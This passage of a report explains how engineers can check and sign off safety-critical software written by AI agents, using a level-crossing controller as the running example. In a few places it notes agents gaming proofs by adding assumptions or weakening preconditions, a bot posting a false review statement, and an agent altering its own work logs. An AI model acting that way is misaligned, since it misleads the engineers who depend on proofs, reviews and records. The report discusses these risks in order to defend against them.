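Professionals who specify safety-critical systems also find the work hard. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch. It found that 44% of them considered formal notation at least slightly hard to understand, while 34% considered it at least slightly easy. Even among the 11 who called themselves experts, five found it hard and three found it easy. One safety engineer wrote of temporal-logic formulas that "often you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

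Of the 41 engineers, 73% found it hard to identify inconsistent specifications, such as requirements for a system's parts that don't together ensure the requirement for the whole. A model checker, which searches a model of the system for behavior that breaks a rule, can find such inconsistencies and return a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the violation. In the study's second part, 13 engineers tried a tool that explains a counterexample by identifying the component and the requirement at fault. Most thought they understood the problem better and faster with the tool than with the model checker's raw output.

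These are all opinions, and the study didn't measure how many errors anyone found. A signer also needs more than consistency. Rule 2 is consistent, and so is a specification for a barrier that never opens. As one of the engineers said, "there is no benefit from making your (flawed) specification consistent".

#### Trained signers with time and tools

None of these experiments resembles a careful sign-off. Siu and colleagues' participants were new to the task, worked without tools and had little to lose by being wrong. Kaufman and Murali's programmers spent a little over two minutes on each question. Greenman and colleagues told the 57 students to check only the syntax of their formulas, though software could have shown them what the formulas meant. A signer might have a week, a model checker, colleagues to consult and a license that a mistake could put at risk. The experiments don't establish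 that such a person accepts half of all faulty specifications.

The proportion of faulty specifications was artificial too. Siu and colleagues, like Kaufman and Murali, made half of their specifications invalid. If only one in fifty is wrong at a real company, reviewers will be right more often, but they may get used to approving and miss a larger share of the faulty ones.

The experiments also provide no evidence that trained signers do well. Siu and colleagues suggest that practice in breaking rules may be more useful than practice in writing them, and that people who teach formal methods could learn from how auditors train. The finding most likely to apply to signers is that confidence is a poor guide to correctness, since this was true of both programmers and formal-methods experts. A signer who feels sure of a specification after reading it still needs another reason to trust it.

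### A procedure for checking a specification

The following steps would have exposed both faults at the level crossing. They replace "Does this look right?" with questions that are harder to answer with a habitual yes.

#### Restate each clause in plain words

The signer should write the restatement before reading the agent's explanation, since an incomplete explanation can make a reader less accurate and more confident. Rule 1 becomes "when a train enters the approach section, the controller sends a command to lower the barrier". The signer can then ask what each noun refers to. The clause includes a train, a controller and a command, but not where the barrier is or how long anything takes.

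Someone who knows crossings should read the restatement too. They don't need to know any logic to object that a command isn't a barrier.

#### Ask what the specification allows and forbids

The signer should ask for an example of behavior that satisfies each clause and an example that breaks it, and should look especially for something bad that the clause allows. For rule 1, the request might be for a case in which a train is on the crossing while the barrier isn't fully down. If the model includes the speed of the train and the barrier, a tool can return this:

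| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Train enters the approach section; controller sends lowering command |
| 7.5 s | Train reaches the crossing; barrier still moving |
| 8 s | Barrier fully down |

For rule 2, the signer could ask how long the barrier may stay down with no train nearby, and the answer would be "forever".

Greenman and colleagues suspect that asking participants for one example of each kind would have prevented some of their misreadings. In Kaufman and Murali's think-aloud sessions, developers mostly looked for a counterexample only after they suspected an error. The procedure should therefore require a counterexample for every clause, including those that look fine.

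Tools can produce these examples. The specification language Alloy generates and draws them, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) recommends showing them to experts in the subject. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a similar tool for signal temporal logic. The tool's developers, who were trained in logic, used it to correct their own formulas for dangerous driving situations.

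#### Test it against bad programs

A good specification should rule out bad programs, so the signer can have someone write several bad programs and check whether any meet the specification. Thinking about bad controllers for the crossing soon leads to a third rule. Once the approach section and the crossing are clear, the barrier must be fully up within 15 seconds and stay up, unless another train enters the approach.

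| Bad controller | Satisfies rule 1? | Satisfies rule 2? | Satisfies rule 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the command on time, but the barrier closes half a second late | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lowers the barrier, then raises it two seconds later | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raises the barrier after one train while another is approaching | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps sending the lowering command and never raises the barrier | Yes | Yes | No |

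Rule 1 allows all four, but Rules 2 and 3 together exclude them. The rules might still allow a fifth that nobody thought of. The words "and stay up" are there because a controller could otherwise raise the barrier for one second and lower it again.

Hickey's proposal automates this step. A tool plants bugs in the agent's program and checks that the proof fails for each one. Another check requires a proof that at least one input meets the specification's preconditions and produces an acceptable result. If the preconditions contradict each other, no input meets them, so every program satisfies the specification, including useless ones. For the crossing, an equivalent check would require an example in which a train passes and the barrier opens afterwards.

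#### Check the assumptions about the environment

Rules 2 and 3 can't both hold at this crossing. Rule 3 requires the barrier to be fully up when no train is near, so a train traveling at 40 meters per second arrives before the barrier can close. Agents will fail to prove both rules, and this failure is useful because it points to a fault in the track layout. At that speed, the approach section needs to be at least 320 meters long, plus any allowance for a slow sensor.

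The danger is that agents complete the proof by adding an assumption. If no train exceeds 37 meters per second, a train takes at least 8.1 seconds to cover 300 meters, and both rules become provable. The assumption might appear as one number in a list of definitions, where it would look harmless.

The signer should therefore list every number and condition in the specification that comes from the outside world, and find out who can confirm each one. The railway can confirm the top speed, and the barrier's manufacturer can confirm the lowering time, preferably for a cold day with a strong wind. Hickey also recommends locking the specification while agents work on the code and proof, because an agent may otherwise weaken a precondition to complete a difficult proof.

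#### Have someone else write acceptance cases

Someone who didn't produce the code should write concrete cases from the original request before reading the specification. For the crossing, these might include the fastest train with the slowest barrier, an hour with no trains, and two trains from opposite directions. The first case exposes the fault in rule 1, and the second exposes the fault in rule 2.

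A person who knows road traffic might add the case of a car still on the crossing when the barrier comes down. None of the three rules covers this case, so it would reveal a missing requirement. An independently written check also caught the swapped fields in the SSH software.

Hickey proposes giving this job to a separate AI agent, which writes cases from the request in ordinary language. The specification must then imply the expected results. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, preferably with a model from a different company. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a related approach, in which AI writes the specification in two formal languages with very different structures and a tool checks that the two versions agree. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. But if the request never mentioned cars, both versions could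 omit them and still agree.

Each of these steps has some support, but none of the experiments tested all five together, so nobody can say what share of wrong specifications they would catch. The steps also take time, and a signer should agree with the developer on how much to allow before the agents start.

### One person directing the agents

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project in which one person relied on checking specifications instead of reading proofs. Over five weeks in July and August 2026, Hickey spent evenings and weekends directing five long-running AI agents on consumer subscriptions. The agents produced a compiler, a small program for running several tasks at once, a processor design and more than 320,000 lines of mathematics in Lean. No human read any of the proofs or wrote any of the hardware code.

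Hickey starts by writing the objective in prose. A critical review follows, to find contradictions and gaps and to record what the objective deliberately leaves out. The person then answers questions in a recorded interview to settle what they want. The result is a full set of requirements, still in prose, with success criteria that nobody may change once work begins. In Hickey's view, a specification written after the code only describes the code.

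For the crossing, an interviewer might ask how long the road may stay closed when no train is near. The answer would supply most of rule 3 before anyone wrote a formula. The recording of the interview would also help a licensed engineer show a state board that the engineer, not the agent, made the decisions.

#### Simpler restatements with a proof attached

Each piece of work also comes with what Hickey calls certificates, which restate the specification in simpler terms. An ordinary explanation may be wrong, as Kaufman and Murali's were in some of their test conditions. A certificate comes with a proof, which the kernel checks, that the restatement follows from the full specification:

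```
full specification → restatement
```

A restatement therefore can't be stronger than the full specification. If the proof about the crossing assumes that no train exceeds 37 meters per second, a restatement that drops this assumption makes a stronger claim, and the kernel won't accept it unless that claim also follows. A reader of the certificate would therefore see the speed limit. Few explanations in ordinary language come with a check against omitting such an assumption.

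The restatement may promise less, however, and what it omits may be important. Suppose the full specification is "the barrier is always down". It follows that the barrier is down whenever a train is on the crossing, so the kernel accepts this as a restatement:

```
barrier always down → (train on crossing → barrier fully down)
```

The signer reads a sensible safety rule and cannot tell from it that the road will never open. The restatement is true of the program, and a signer could safely vouch for that one property. It would be a mistake to treat the restatement as a summary of everything the program does.

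A developer could also prove the implication in the opposite direction, which would show that the two versions are equivalent and the restatement leaves nothing out. But an equivalent restatement may be nearly as hard to read as the original. When the restatement is weaker, the signer should ask for a list of what it leaves out, and still put the full specification through the other checks.

Besides relying on certificates, Hickey questions the agents about what a term means, why a condition is there, or what would change under a different assumption, and they answer with further statements that the kernel has checked. This is close to asking what a specification allows and forbids, but how well it works depends on how good the questions are.

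#### The limits of one expert's case

The project shows that one person can work this way, but not how often the resulting specifications are right. Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record, which is what a sound kernel should ensure. The project's log of errors, mostly in designs and claims, reached number 256 in two weeks. It includes only errors that someone or something caught, so a specification that Hickey misread and approved wouldn't be in it.

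The verification was also uneven. In the processor design that Hickey first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from descriptions that the Lean kernel had checked, and the other 614 came from hardware code that agents wrote directly. Hickey states which tool checked each part. The chips aren't due until May 2027, so nobody has tested the physical device.

The method still required human attention. Hickey worked for about 37 hours, including short breaks, in a measured period of just under five days, or nearly eight hours a day. Over the whole project, he held 20 recorded sessions to rule on design decisions. By his account, his involvement grew and shifted from operating the tools to deciding what the statements should be.

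Hickey has worked on formal reasoning since the 1990s and helped build a proof system. He does not claim that other people would get the same results. Much of the method depends on noticing that a statement is slightly wrong and knowing what to ask next, and an engineer who learned Lean last year would have much less experience to draw on.

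## Deciding how much of the code to read

A signer who is satisfied with the specification still has to decide how much of the code to read. They can read all of it, read selected parts, or read none and rely on the proof and the tests. Any of these can be defensible, provided the signer claims no more than the reading supports.

### What each choice can justify

A signer who has read everything can state that a competent person examined every line and found nothing wrong. That doesn't guarantee the code is correct, because readers miss things. Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspections in 1976, with trained moderators, small teams and written checklists. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), he reported that inspections caught most errors before testing began, and in some cases up to 80%, which still left about a fifth undetected.

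A signer who has read selected parts of the code can vouch for those parts and defend choosing them. For everything else, the signature rests on the proof and the tests, and anyone relying on the signature needs to know which parts the signer read.

A signer who has read none of the code can still state that the proof checker accepted a proof of certain properties for this exact version, that the specification matches what people wanted, and that the tests passed. But the signer can't say that anyone reviewed the code. Under Hickey's proposal, signing without reading the code would be the normal way to work.

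A proof makes some reading unnecessary. If GNATprove has shown that a program never reads past the end of an array, nobody needs to look for that error. But reading the code can also reveal what the specification left out. Anyone who opened the file for the pump that delivers nothing, for example, would have seen that the program always returned `0`. If a piece of code is short and dangerous, it is worth spending a few minutes reading it to check the specification.

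### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects accept changes from strangers, so they have had to decide what a contributor must do before submitting something an AI wrote. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Of those, 92 allow AI-assisted work and 26 discourage it. Sixty require contributors to disclose AI use, and 88 require a "human in the loop", meaning a person must take part.

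Projects differ in how well they require contributors to know AI-assisted code. The policy of Ghostty, a terminal program, is that "the human-in-the-loop must fully understand all code", and that people who can't explain their changes without an AI tool should not contribute. Selenium, a tool for testing websites, requires contributors to "read, review, and understand all AI-assisted output before requesting review". Storybook requires a real person behind every contribution, and Keras places ultimate responsibility on the human author. Someone could meet either of these last two requirements, as described here, without reading the code.

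The 88 policies show wide agreement that a person must answer for a change, but much less on how closely that person must read it. The researchers found no AI policy in the other 882 repositories.

#### The Linux kernel

A change to the Linux kernel carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by", followed by the submitter's real name. Despite the wording, this is not sign-off in the sense of a statement that work meets its requirements. It refers to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which *Sign your work* reproduces. The submitter certifies one of three things:

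- they created the change, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source license;
- it builds on earlier work whose license, to the best of their knowledge, lets them submit it;
- another person who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they have not modified it.

The submitter also agrees that the project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely. The certificate covers where the code came from, not whether it works.

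This certificate is an awkward fit for an agent's work. If an agent wrote the whole change, the submitter may not have created any of it, and the agent is not "some other person" who could have certified it first. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's maintainers agreed at their 2025 summit that purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome and that human accountability was non-negotiable. The resulting rule shipped with Linux 7.0.

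The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. It requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing and take full responsibility for the contribution. The duty to read the code comes from this rule, not from the certificate of origin behind the "Signed-off-by" line. The documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that submitters should understand everything they submit, be able to defend it, and expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of it a tool generated.

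The kernel's "Reviewed-by" line comes closer to sign-off because it gives a named reviewer's opinion that a change is suitable. In May 2026, after a bot posted one, the developer Krzysztof Kozlowski objected on the mailing list that a bot cannot make such a statement. Another participant asked where that rule was written, since the AI policy covered only contributions. The answer, in *Stop false review statements*, was that the existing policy calls the line "a statement of opinion" and begins it with the word "I", which a tool can't use. This seems the better reading, but someone had to ask, which suggests that the rule needs to be written down.

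Contributors can meet these strict rules because most of them submit modest changes to existing programs. Reading a hundred new lines carefully might take half an hour. A signer who receives an entire program from an agent would have far more to read under the same rules.

### What experienced developers do

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compares what four well-known programmers wrote in 2025 about working with agents. All four accepted full responsibility for the result, but they disagreed about reading the code.

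Armin Ronacher wrote "I still review every line" and judged each line as if he had written it. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops Ghostty, urged people never to ship AI-written code without a thorough manual review. If an agent fixed a bug and he couldn't understand how, he removed the fix. But Peter Steinberger admitted that "most code I don't read". He watched the agent's output go past, looked at key parts, and relied on knowing the components and how the system fitted together. Simon Willison emphasized evidence. He wanted developers to see the code work for themselves and to include an automated test that fails if someone removes the change.

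Hashimoto was less strict in practice than his advice suggests. He called some agent-written simulation code "pretty gross" but kept it because it wasn't part of the released program. This exception was sensible, since a fault there could do little harm to users.

Steinberger's approach is the hardest to reconcile with a formal signature. He was describing his own projects, where he could ask the agent to change whatever he didn't like. An independent safety assessor who wrote "most code I don't read" would have to explain what they did instead, and knowing how the components fit together would not be enough. A proof could replace some of the reading, though none of the four relied on one in the passages that Ververs and colleagues quote. The writings are about a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since, so any of the four may work differently now.

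### How long a full reading takes

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied how review speed affects defect removal in two sets of 371 and 246 programs. Slides from a conference of NDIA, a US defense industry association, cite a classic guideline of about 200 lines of code an hour. CM Crossroads reports that a study by a company that sells review tools recommends reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour and no more than 400 lines at a time.

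Agents wrote about 75,900 lines of Philipp's security software. One reading at the classic rate would take

```
75,900 lines ÷ 200 lines per hour ≈ 380 hours
```

Even at 500 lines an hour, the reading would take about 150 hours. These guidelines are based on code that people wrote, and nobody has established the right speed for agent-written code that comes with contracts and proofs. Proofs might allow a faster pace because the reader can ignore some kinds of error, but unfamiliar code with no author to ask might require a slower one.

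Few people can review code attentively for eight hours a day. A signer who managed four would need 95 working days, or about 19 weeks, to read this collection. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies and found that they spent a median of three hours a week on review. At that rate, the collection would take almost two and a half years.

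Five people reading four hours a day could finish in about four weeks, but no one would have read the whole program, and the signer would be relying on four colleagues. Each reader might understand their own fifth and still miss a fault in how two of the fifths interact.

The reading also goes out of date. If the agents change a tenth of the lines every week while the signer is reading, that creates about 7,600 lines, or 38 hours, of new reading each week, and a full-time reader would have almost no time for the rest. A signer who promises to read everything therefore needs a date after which the agents stop changing the code. If the developer then finds a fault and has an agent fix it, someone has to read the fix and decide what else it affects.

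If the deadline allows only 40 hours, the signer can read about 8,000 lines, or a little over a tenth of the collection. Isolated faults are easy to miss in a sample that small. If ten are scattered through the code, a random tenth has about a one in three chance of containing none of them. Random reading is therefore a poor use of limited time if the signer has any idea where the dangerous faults are likely to be.

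### Experiments on review and understanding

People might read AI-written code less carefully because they trust it, or more carefully because they don't. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tested this by tracking reviewers' eye movements. Each participant reviewed four Python files, which averaged 77 lines and contained planted faults, in sessions of up to ten minutes. The researchers labeled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool and showed the same segments to other participants without the label. Reviewers spent more time on labeled code but did not scrutinize it differently. Since the code was the same either way, the label must have caused the extra time.

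This matters for deadlines, because telling reviewers that an agent wrote the code may slow them down without making them more thorough. However, the files were tiny, and reviewing 77 lines in ten minutes is very different from starting a two-hundredth hour of reviewing a signaling program.

#### Starting from an AI's review

A signer with too much to read might ask an AI model to review the code first. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this with 29 developers, who did some reviews from scratch and started others from a ChatGPT review that they could edit, extend or discard. When they started from the AI's review, they found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. Kamalı and colleagues take this as a sign that automated support can draw attention toward the easier problems. A signer is mainly concerned with the few faults that could hurt someone, so a longer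 list of minor ones may even be a distraction.

Developers still seem to like getting the AI's review first. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, tried one tool that offered a finished review and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the finished review, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment recorded their preferences, which are not good evidence that they found more faults.

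Better models might find the serious faults themselves. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several Python functions and asked AI models to find them. The detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model, and was lowest where recognizing the bug required specialized knowledge. One function, for example, used the wrong interpolation method to fill in missing rates. In all five runs, the AI reviewer flagged an assumption that the data was sorted, missed the real bug and declared the code correct.

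The experiment was small, with five functions at a time, and newer models would probably do better. But the pattern suggests that an AI reviewer is most likely to miss code that breaks the medical conventions, so a signer who knows those conventions should check that the pump's code follows them.

#### Understanding after delegation

A signer who did part of the work, as an engineer in responsible charge must, may also have learned less from it than expected. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could produce the full answer to both tasks, and the rest had none. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

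The group with AI scored 17% lower and wasn't significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. Participants without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

Results within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
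|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

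The top and fourth rows are the most relevant to sign-off. In both, the AI wrote the code, and the main difference is that two people then asked about it until they understood it, which took about four and a half minutes longer. The participants in the bottom row took the longest and learned the least, which is discouraging for anyone who plans to review a program by asking an agent whether it is correct.

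These groups are far too small to support firm conclusions. Participants also chose their own approach, so the two who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The randomized comparison between people with and without AI is stronger evidence, but it concerns learning a new library in about half an hour, so it doesn't show that an experienced engineer loses skills by delegating for a year. The assistant was also a chatbot running GPT-4o, an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a worse effect because using them takes less thought, but they didn't test this.

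None of these experiments measured the share of serious faults that a careful reader finds in a large agent-written program, which is the figure a signer would most want. The nearest evidence is from Kaufman and Murali's study, where programmers recognized about half of the wrong AI-written assertions, but each assertion was a single line.

### What surveys and project records add

Records of real projects are more realistic than experiments, but they make causes harder to identify. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The AI-generated code may have been worse, or reviewers may have been more suspicious of it, as the eye-tracking experiment would suggest. Developers adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions,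 a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in the size and complexity of the code, which gives the next reader more to read.

Surveys show what developers believe and how they say they work. Ververs and colleagues also surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, and nearly all of those who answered agreed that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes. Almost two-thirds worked in Germany, and the researchers don't treat the sample as representative. Agreeing that developers must be accountable doesn't show that the respondents read the code.

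In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) drew up guidelines from the answers of 860 Microsoft developers and tested them a year later on 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer. The developers described handing over work they could verify and keeping judgment and accountability for themselves. This is a reasonable principle for a signer too, since a machine-checked proof makes some work very easy to verify.

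Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that reviewers were willing to put effort into AI-written changes that had a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and an identifiable person who would look after them. Rahman and colleagues call the work that falls on the reviewer when these are missing "reviewability debt". A signer could reasonably send back an agent-written program that arrives without these four things before spending time on it.

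Dorner and colleagues found that 47% of developers expected to spend more time on review in five years and 23% expected to spend less. Several expected to have more code to read because AI would write so much of it. One doubted that AI could both write and review code, because it would miss its own mistakes.

### Choosing what to read

Unless the program is small, the signer will have to choose. The evidence on AI-made reviews is a reason not to let the agent's own summary decide where to look. It is better to start from a list of what the proofs cover and to read:

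- code that no proof covers, or for which the proof rules out only crashes;
- code that deals directly with hardware or people, such as a motor driver or the screen that displays a dose;
- code where a proof assumes something, along with whatever is supposed to make the assumption true;
- code whose failure would do the most harm, even if it has a proof.

Nobody has tested this rule against other ways of choosing, but it follows from the limits of what proofs cover. It would have led a reader to the code that derives the SSH keys, because no contract specified the order of the fields.

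The first category can be enormous, so the signer has to rank it by harm. Suppose the infusion pump's full software is 20,000 lines long and the signer has 35 hours, enough for 7,000 lines at the classic rate. The hours might go like this:

| Part of the program | Lines | Evidence | Lines to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose calculation | 800 | Proof that it meets the specification | 800 |
| Motor driver | 1,500 | Tests only | 1,500 |
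| Keypad and display | 2,200 | Tests only | 2,200 |
| Sensors and alarms | 1,300 | Proof that assumes sensor readings arrive on time | 1,300 |
| Hospital network connection | 5,200 | Proof of no run-time errors | 700 |
| Usage log and reports | 9,000 | Proof of no run-time errors | 500 |

The signer reads the dose calculation even though it has a proof, because the code is short and a gap in its specification could kill someone. The signer also has to read all of the sensor code to check whether sensor readings arrive on time, because the alarm proof depends on that.

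For the network connection, the signer reads only the 700 lines that can change a dose limit. This is safe only if the other 4,500 lines can't change one. The signer can ask the agents to prove that, then check the theorem instead of reading those lines. A proof of separation like this may save more reading than any other, because it shows that a large part of the program can't affect the patient's dose.

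The signer reads a random sample of 500 lines from the usage log to test the assumption that the log doesn't matter much. If those lines show that a full log can delay an alarm, the ranking was wrong, and the signer should ask for more time before signing anything.

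## Wording the signed statement and keeping the record behind it

The signed statement should claim only what the signer could defend at an inquiry. It should also state its limits, because a signature alone covers a lot by default. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Professional Seal*, engineers are responsible for all the work on a plan they seal unless they add a note near the seal limiting that responsibility. The New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures* warns that people may treat engineers who seal someone else's work as if they had prepared all of it themselves.

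A signer can legitimately limit the scope of the statement. Under a Texas rule, which Casemine reproduces, one purpose of a seal is to mark out the scope of the engineer's work. The Arizona Board of Technical Registration (2024) goes further and makes engineers responsible for clarifying or disclaiming any part of a document that others prepared.

### Two statements about the level crossing

Suppose the railway has lengthened the approach section at the level crossing to 360 meters, so the fastest train now takes 9 seconds to arrive. The agents have proved both that the barrier is down for every train and that it goes up again afterwards. The engineer in charge might be tempted to sign this:

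> I have reviewed the AI-generated control software for the Mill Lane level crossing. It is formally verified, fully tested and safe to use.

A statement that the engineer could defend is longer:

> This statement covers only release 2.3 of the Mill Lane controller, file digest 5b2e…91a9. Under the assumptions below, Lean accepted proofs that the barrier is fully down whenever a train is on the crossing, and that it is fully up within 15 seconds of the approach and crossing becoming clear and stays up until another train enters the approach. I reran the checker on a clean copy on November 20, 2026. My team tested, but did not prove, that the barrier comes down and stays down if the sensor fails. The proofs assume that no train exceeds 40 meters per second, that the sensor reports each train within 0.5 seconds, and that the barrier comes down within 8 seconds of the command and goes up within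 12. The railway confirmed the speed, and the manufacturers confirmed the other figures. I set the requirements, and AI agents wrote the code, the specification and the proofs. Record CR-114 lists the models, tools and versions. I read the whole specification and the 400 lines of code that drive the barrier. R. Osei read the 900 lines that handle the sensor. Nobody read the other 2,600 lines or the proofs. The software is for this single-track crossing only, with the sensor and barrier named in CR-114. This statement does not cover vehicles stopped on the crossing. It lapses on November 30, 2028, or earlier if anyone changes the software, the equipment or the line speed.

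The broad statement names a crossing but not a version, and agents might produce several versions in a day. The digest in item 1 is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anything in the file does. Anyone at the crossing can recompute it to check whether the installed software is the version the engineer signed for.

Item 2 gives the two properties in words the railway can understand, because "formally verified" could mean almost anything, as the buyers of the VIPER chip discovered. "Fully tested" is no better, since nobody can test every sequence of trains. Item 3 names the behavior supported only by testing, so a railway that worries about sensor failures can ask for more evidence.

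The broad statement mentions no assumptions, so a reader could take it to hold at any speed. Item 4 lists the assumptions and gives the source of each figure, because the engineer can't vouch for the barrier's motor. If the barrier later takes 10 seconds on an icy morning, the railway will know that the proof no longer applies.

"I have reviewed" might describe three weeks' work or ten minutes'. In item 5, the signer admits that nobody read 2,600 lines, so the railway can decide whether proofs and tests are enough for those lines. It is also much better for the railway to learn this from the statement than from an accident inquiry. The item's first sentence matters most to a licensed engineer, who has to show responsible charge as well as careful reading.

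NSPE's ethics board largely left engineers to decide whether to tell a client about AI, but item 6 discloses its use to the client. Recording the exact model lets the railway check what else that model wrote if someone finds a pattern of faults in its work. The log format that Kainan and Hershman propose has separate entries for the model a developer requested and the model that ran.

"Safe to use" is the hardest claim to defend, because safety also depends on drivers, maintenance and the weather. The FAA's *Documenting Compliance Findings*, which contains model wording for DERs, addresses a similar problem in partial approvals. The DER lists any data left unapproved under the words "FAA APPROVAL REQUIRED". For a repair or alteration, the DER also states which other approvals are needed, if known. The railway can see from item 7 that someone else has to deal with stopped vehicles.

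The expiry date in item 8 also has a precedent in one of the FAA's examples, which approves a temporary repair for at most 6,000 landings and no more than 24 months. Two years is an arbitrary period for the crossing, but setting a date means someone has to check whether the assumptions still hold. How far this wording would protect the engineer in court is a separate question.

### When several people sign

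There may be no single engineer who is competent in software, signaling and barrier motors. The Alabama Administrative Code lets two or more engineers sign the same sheet if a note under each seal gives the subject that engineer is responsible for. *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026) describes the same arrangement in North Carolina. When several DERs sign one form, the FAA requires the list of data to show who approved each entry. If the list can't show this, the DERs must use separate forms.

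Split signatures can all be true and still leave a dangerous gap. Suppose one engineer signs that the sensor reports a train within 0.5 seconds. A second signs that the software sends its command at once, and a third signs that the barrier comes down within 8 seconds of its motor getting power. Between the command and the motor is a relay, a kind of switch, which takes 0.7 seconds to operate:

```
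sensor 0.5 s + relay 0.7 s + barrier 8.0 s = 9.2 s
train:  360 m ÷ 40 m/s                     = 9.0 s
```

The train arrives 0.2 seconds before the barrier is down. None of the three engineers made a false statement, but nobody signed for the relay or the total.

As a partial remedy, Massachusetts lets one engineer take responsibility for coordinating a whole project and seal all of it, provided that a qualified engineer who prepared or directly supervised each technical part has signed for that part. For the crossing, the coordinator's most useful task would be to find who guarantees each part's assumptions in another part. The software proof assumes 8 seconds from the command, but the barrier engineer guarantees 8 seconds from power, so comparing the two would reveal the relay between the command and the power.

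AI agents make the coordinator's job more important, because they can divide a program into many parts and give each its own proof. If nobody will sign as coordinator, the people who signed for the parts should say so in their statements. Otherwise the railway may see three signatures and assume they cover everything together.

### When the signer has to refuse

Narrowing the statement doesn't excuse the signer from what the role requires, such as responsible charge. Massachusetts, for example, forbids engineers to adopt work that unregistered people did without a registered engineer's supervision. An engineer who first saw the controller when it was finished can't fix that by writing "reviewed only" beside the seal.

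An engineer who knows of a danger also must not sign. The Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Misconduct* prohibits knowingly sealing a document or product if its use may endanger the public. For example, the approach section might still be 300 meters long, and the agents might have completed their proof by assuming that no train exceeds 37 meters per second. The engineer could list that assumption, and the statement would be true. But an engineer who knows that trains pass at 40 meters per second can't honestly sign it.

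DERs have less freedom over wording than licensed engineers. They can approve part of a submission and leave out the rest, but they must tell the FAA about any concern they have with the data. They also can't use the form just to record that they took part in a project or read some of the code, because the form is only for compliance findings.

An independent safety assessor can recommend acceptance with conditions. But if the assessor ran out of time and the sample was too small to support a judgment, they shouldn't recommend acceptance with a footnote about the sample size.

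### What the record should contain

The signed statement gives conclusions, and an inquiry will want to know how the signer reached them. An agent's session leaves no colleague to question, so the answers have to be in the record. Here is an entry for one decision about the crossing:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent's question | If the sensor stops reporting, should the barrier go up, come down or stay where it is? |
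| Ruling | Come down, and stay down until staff reset it |
| Rejected alternative | Go up and alert the signaler, because a train could arrive before anyone responds |
| Who decided | The signer, October 14, 2026 |
| Evidence | Tests on the installed equipment; no proof |

This record takes a few minutes to write. Without it, an engineer who is asked two years later why the barrier blocked the road for an afternoon could consult only the code, which seldom shows what alternatives someone considered.

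A full record would include:

- the prompts, and the documents the agents read;
- the questions agents raised, the gaps they filled and the rulings people made;
- the alternatives that people or agents rejected, with reasons;
- the result of every check, including the failures;
- who read which files, in which version;
- the versions of the models, tools and proof checker.

Failed checks can be the most revealing part of the record, but they are easy to throw away once everything passes. If the proof failed nine times and then succeeded after an agent added a speed limit, the signer should examine that limit.

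#### Signed logs of agents' work

Kainan and Hershman's *Agentic process evidence* (October 2026) proposes a way to collect much of this automatically. Software attached to the agent logs each session, including the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, its replies, and its tool calls (requests to run a program or open a file). When the work is done, the software produces a signed statement that links the logs to the exact code the sessions affected and names an accountable owner. A checkpoint before release can then block code whose evidence is missing or altered.

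The logs and the signing key must be kept where the agent can't reach them, or the agent could alter the record of what it did. Even then, the logs cover only the sessions that the software captured. The format can also include a human reviewer's name, but it doesn't record what that person read. In the worked example, the owner and the reviewer are the same developer. The format also has no separate entries for human rulings or rejected alternatives. These might appear in the logs, but a signer would do well to record them separately.

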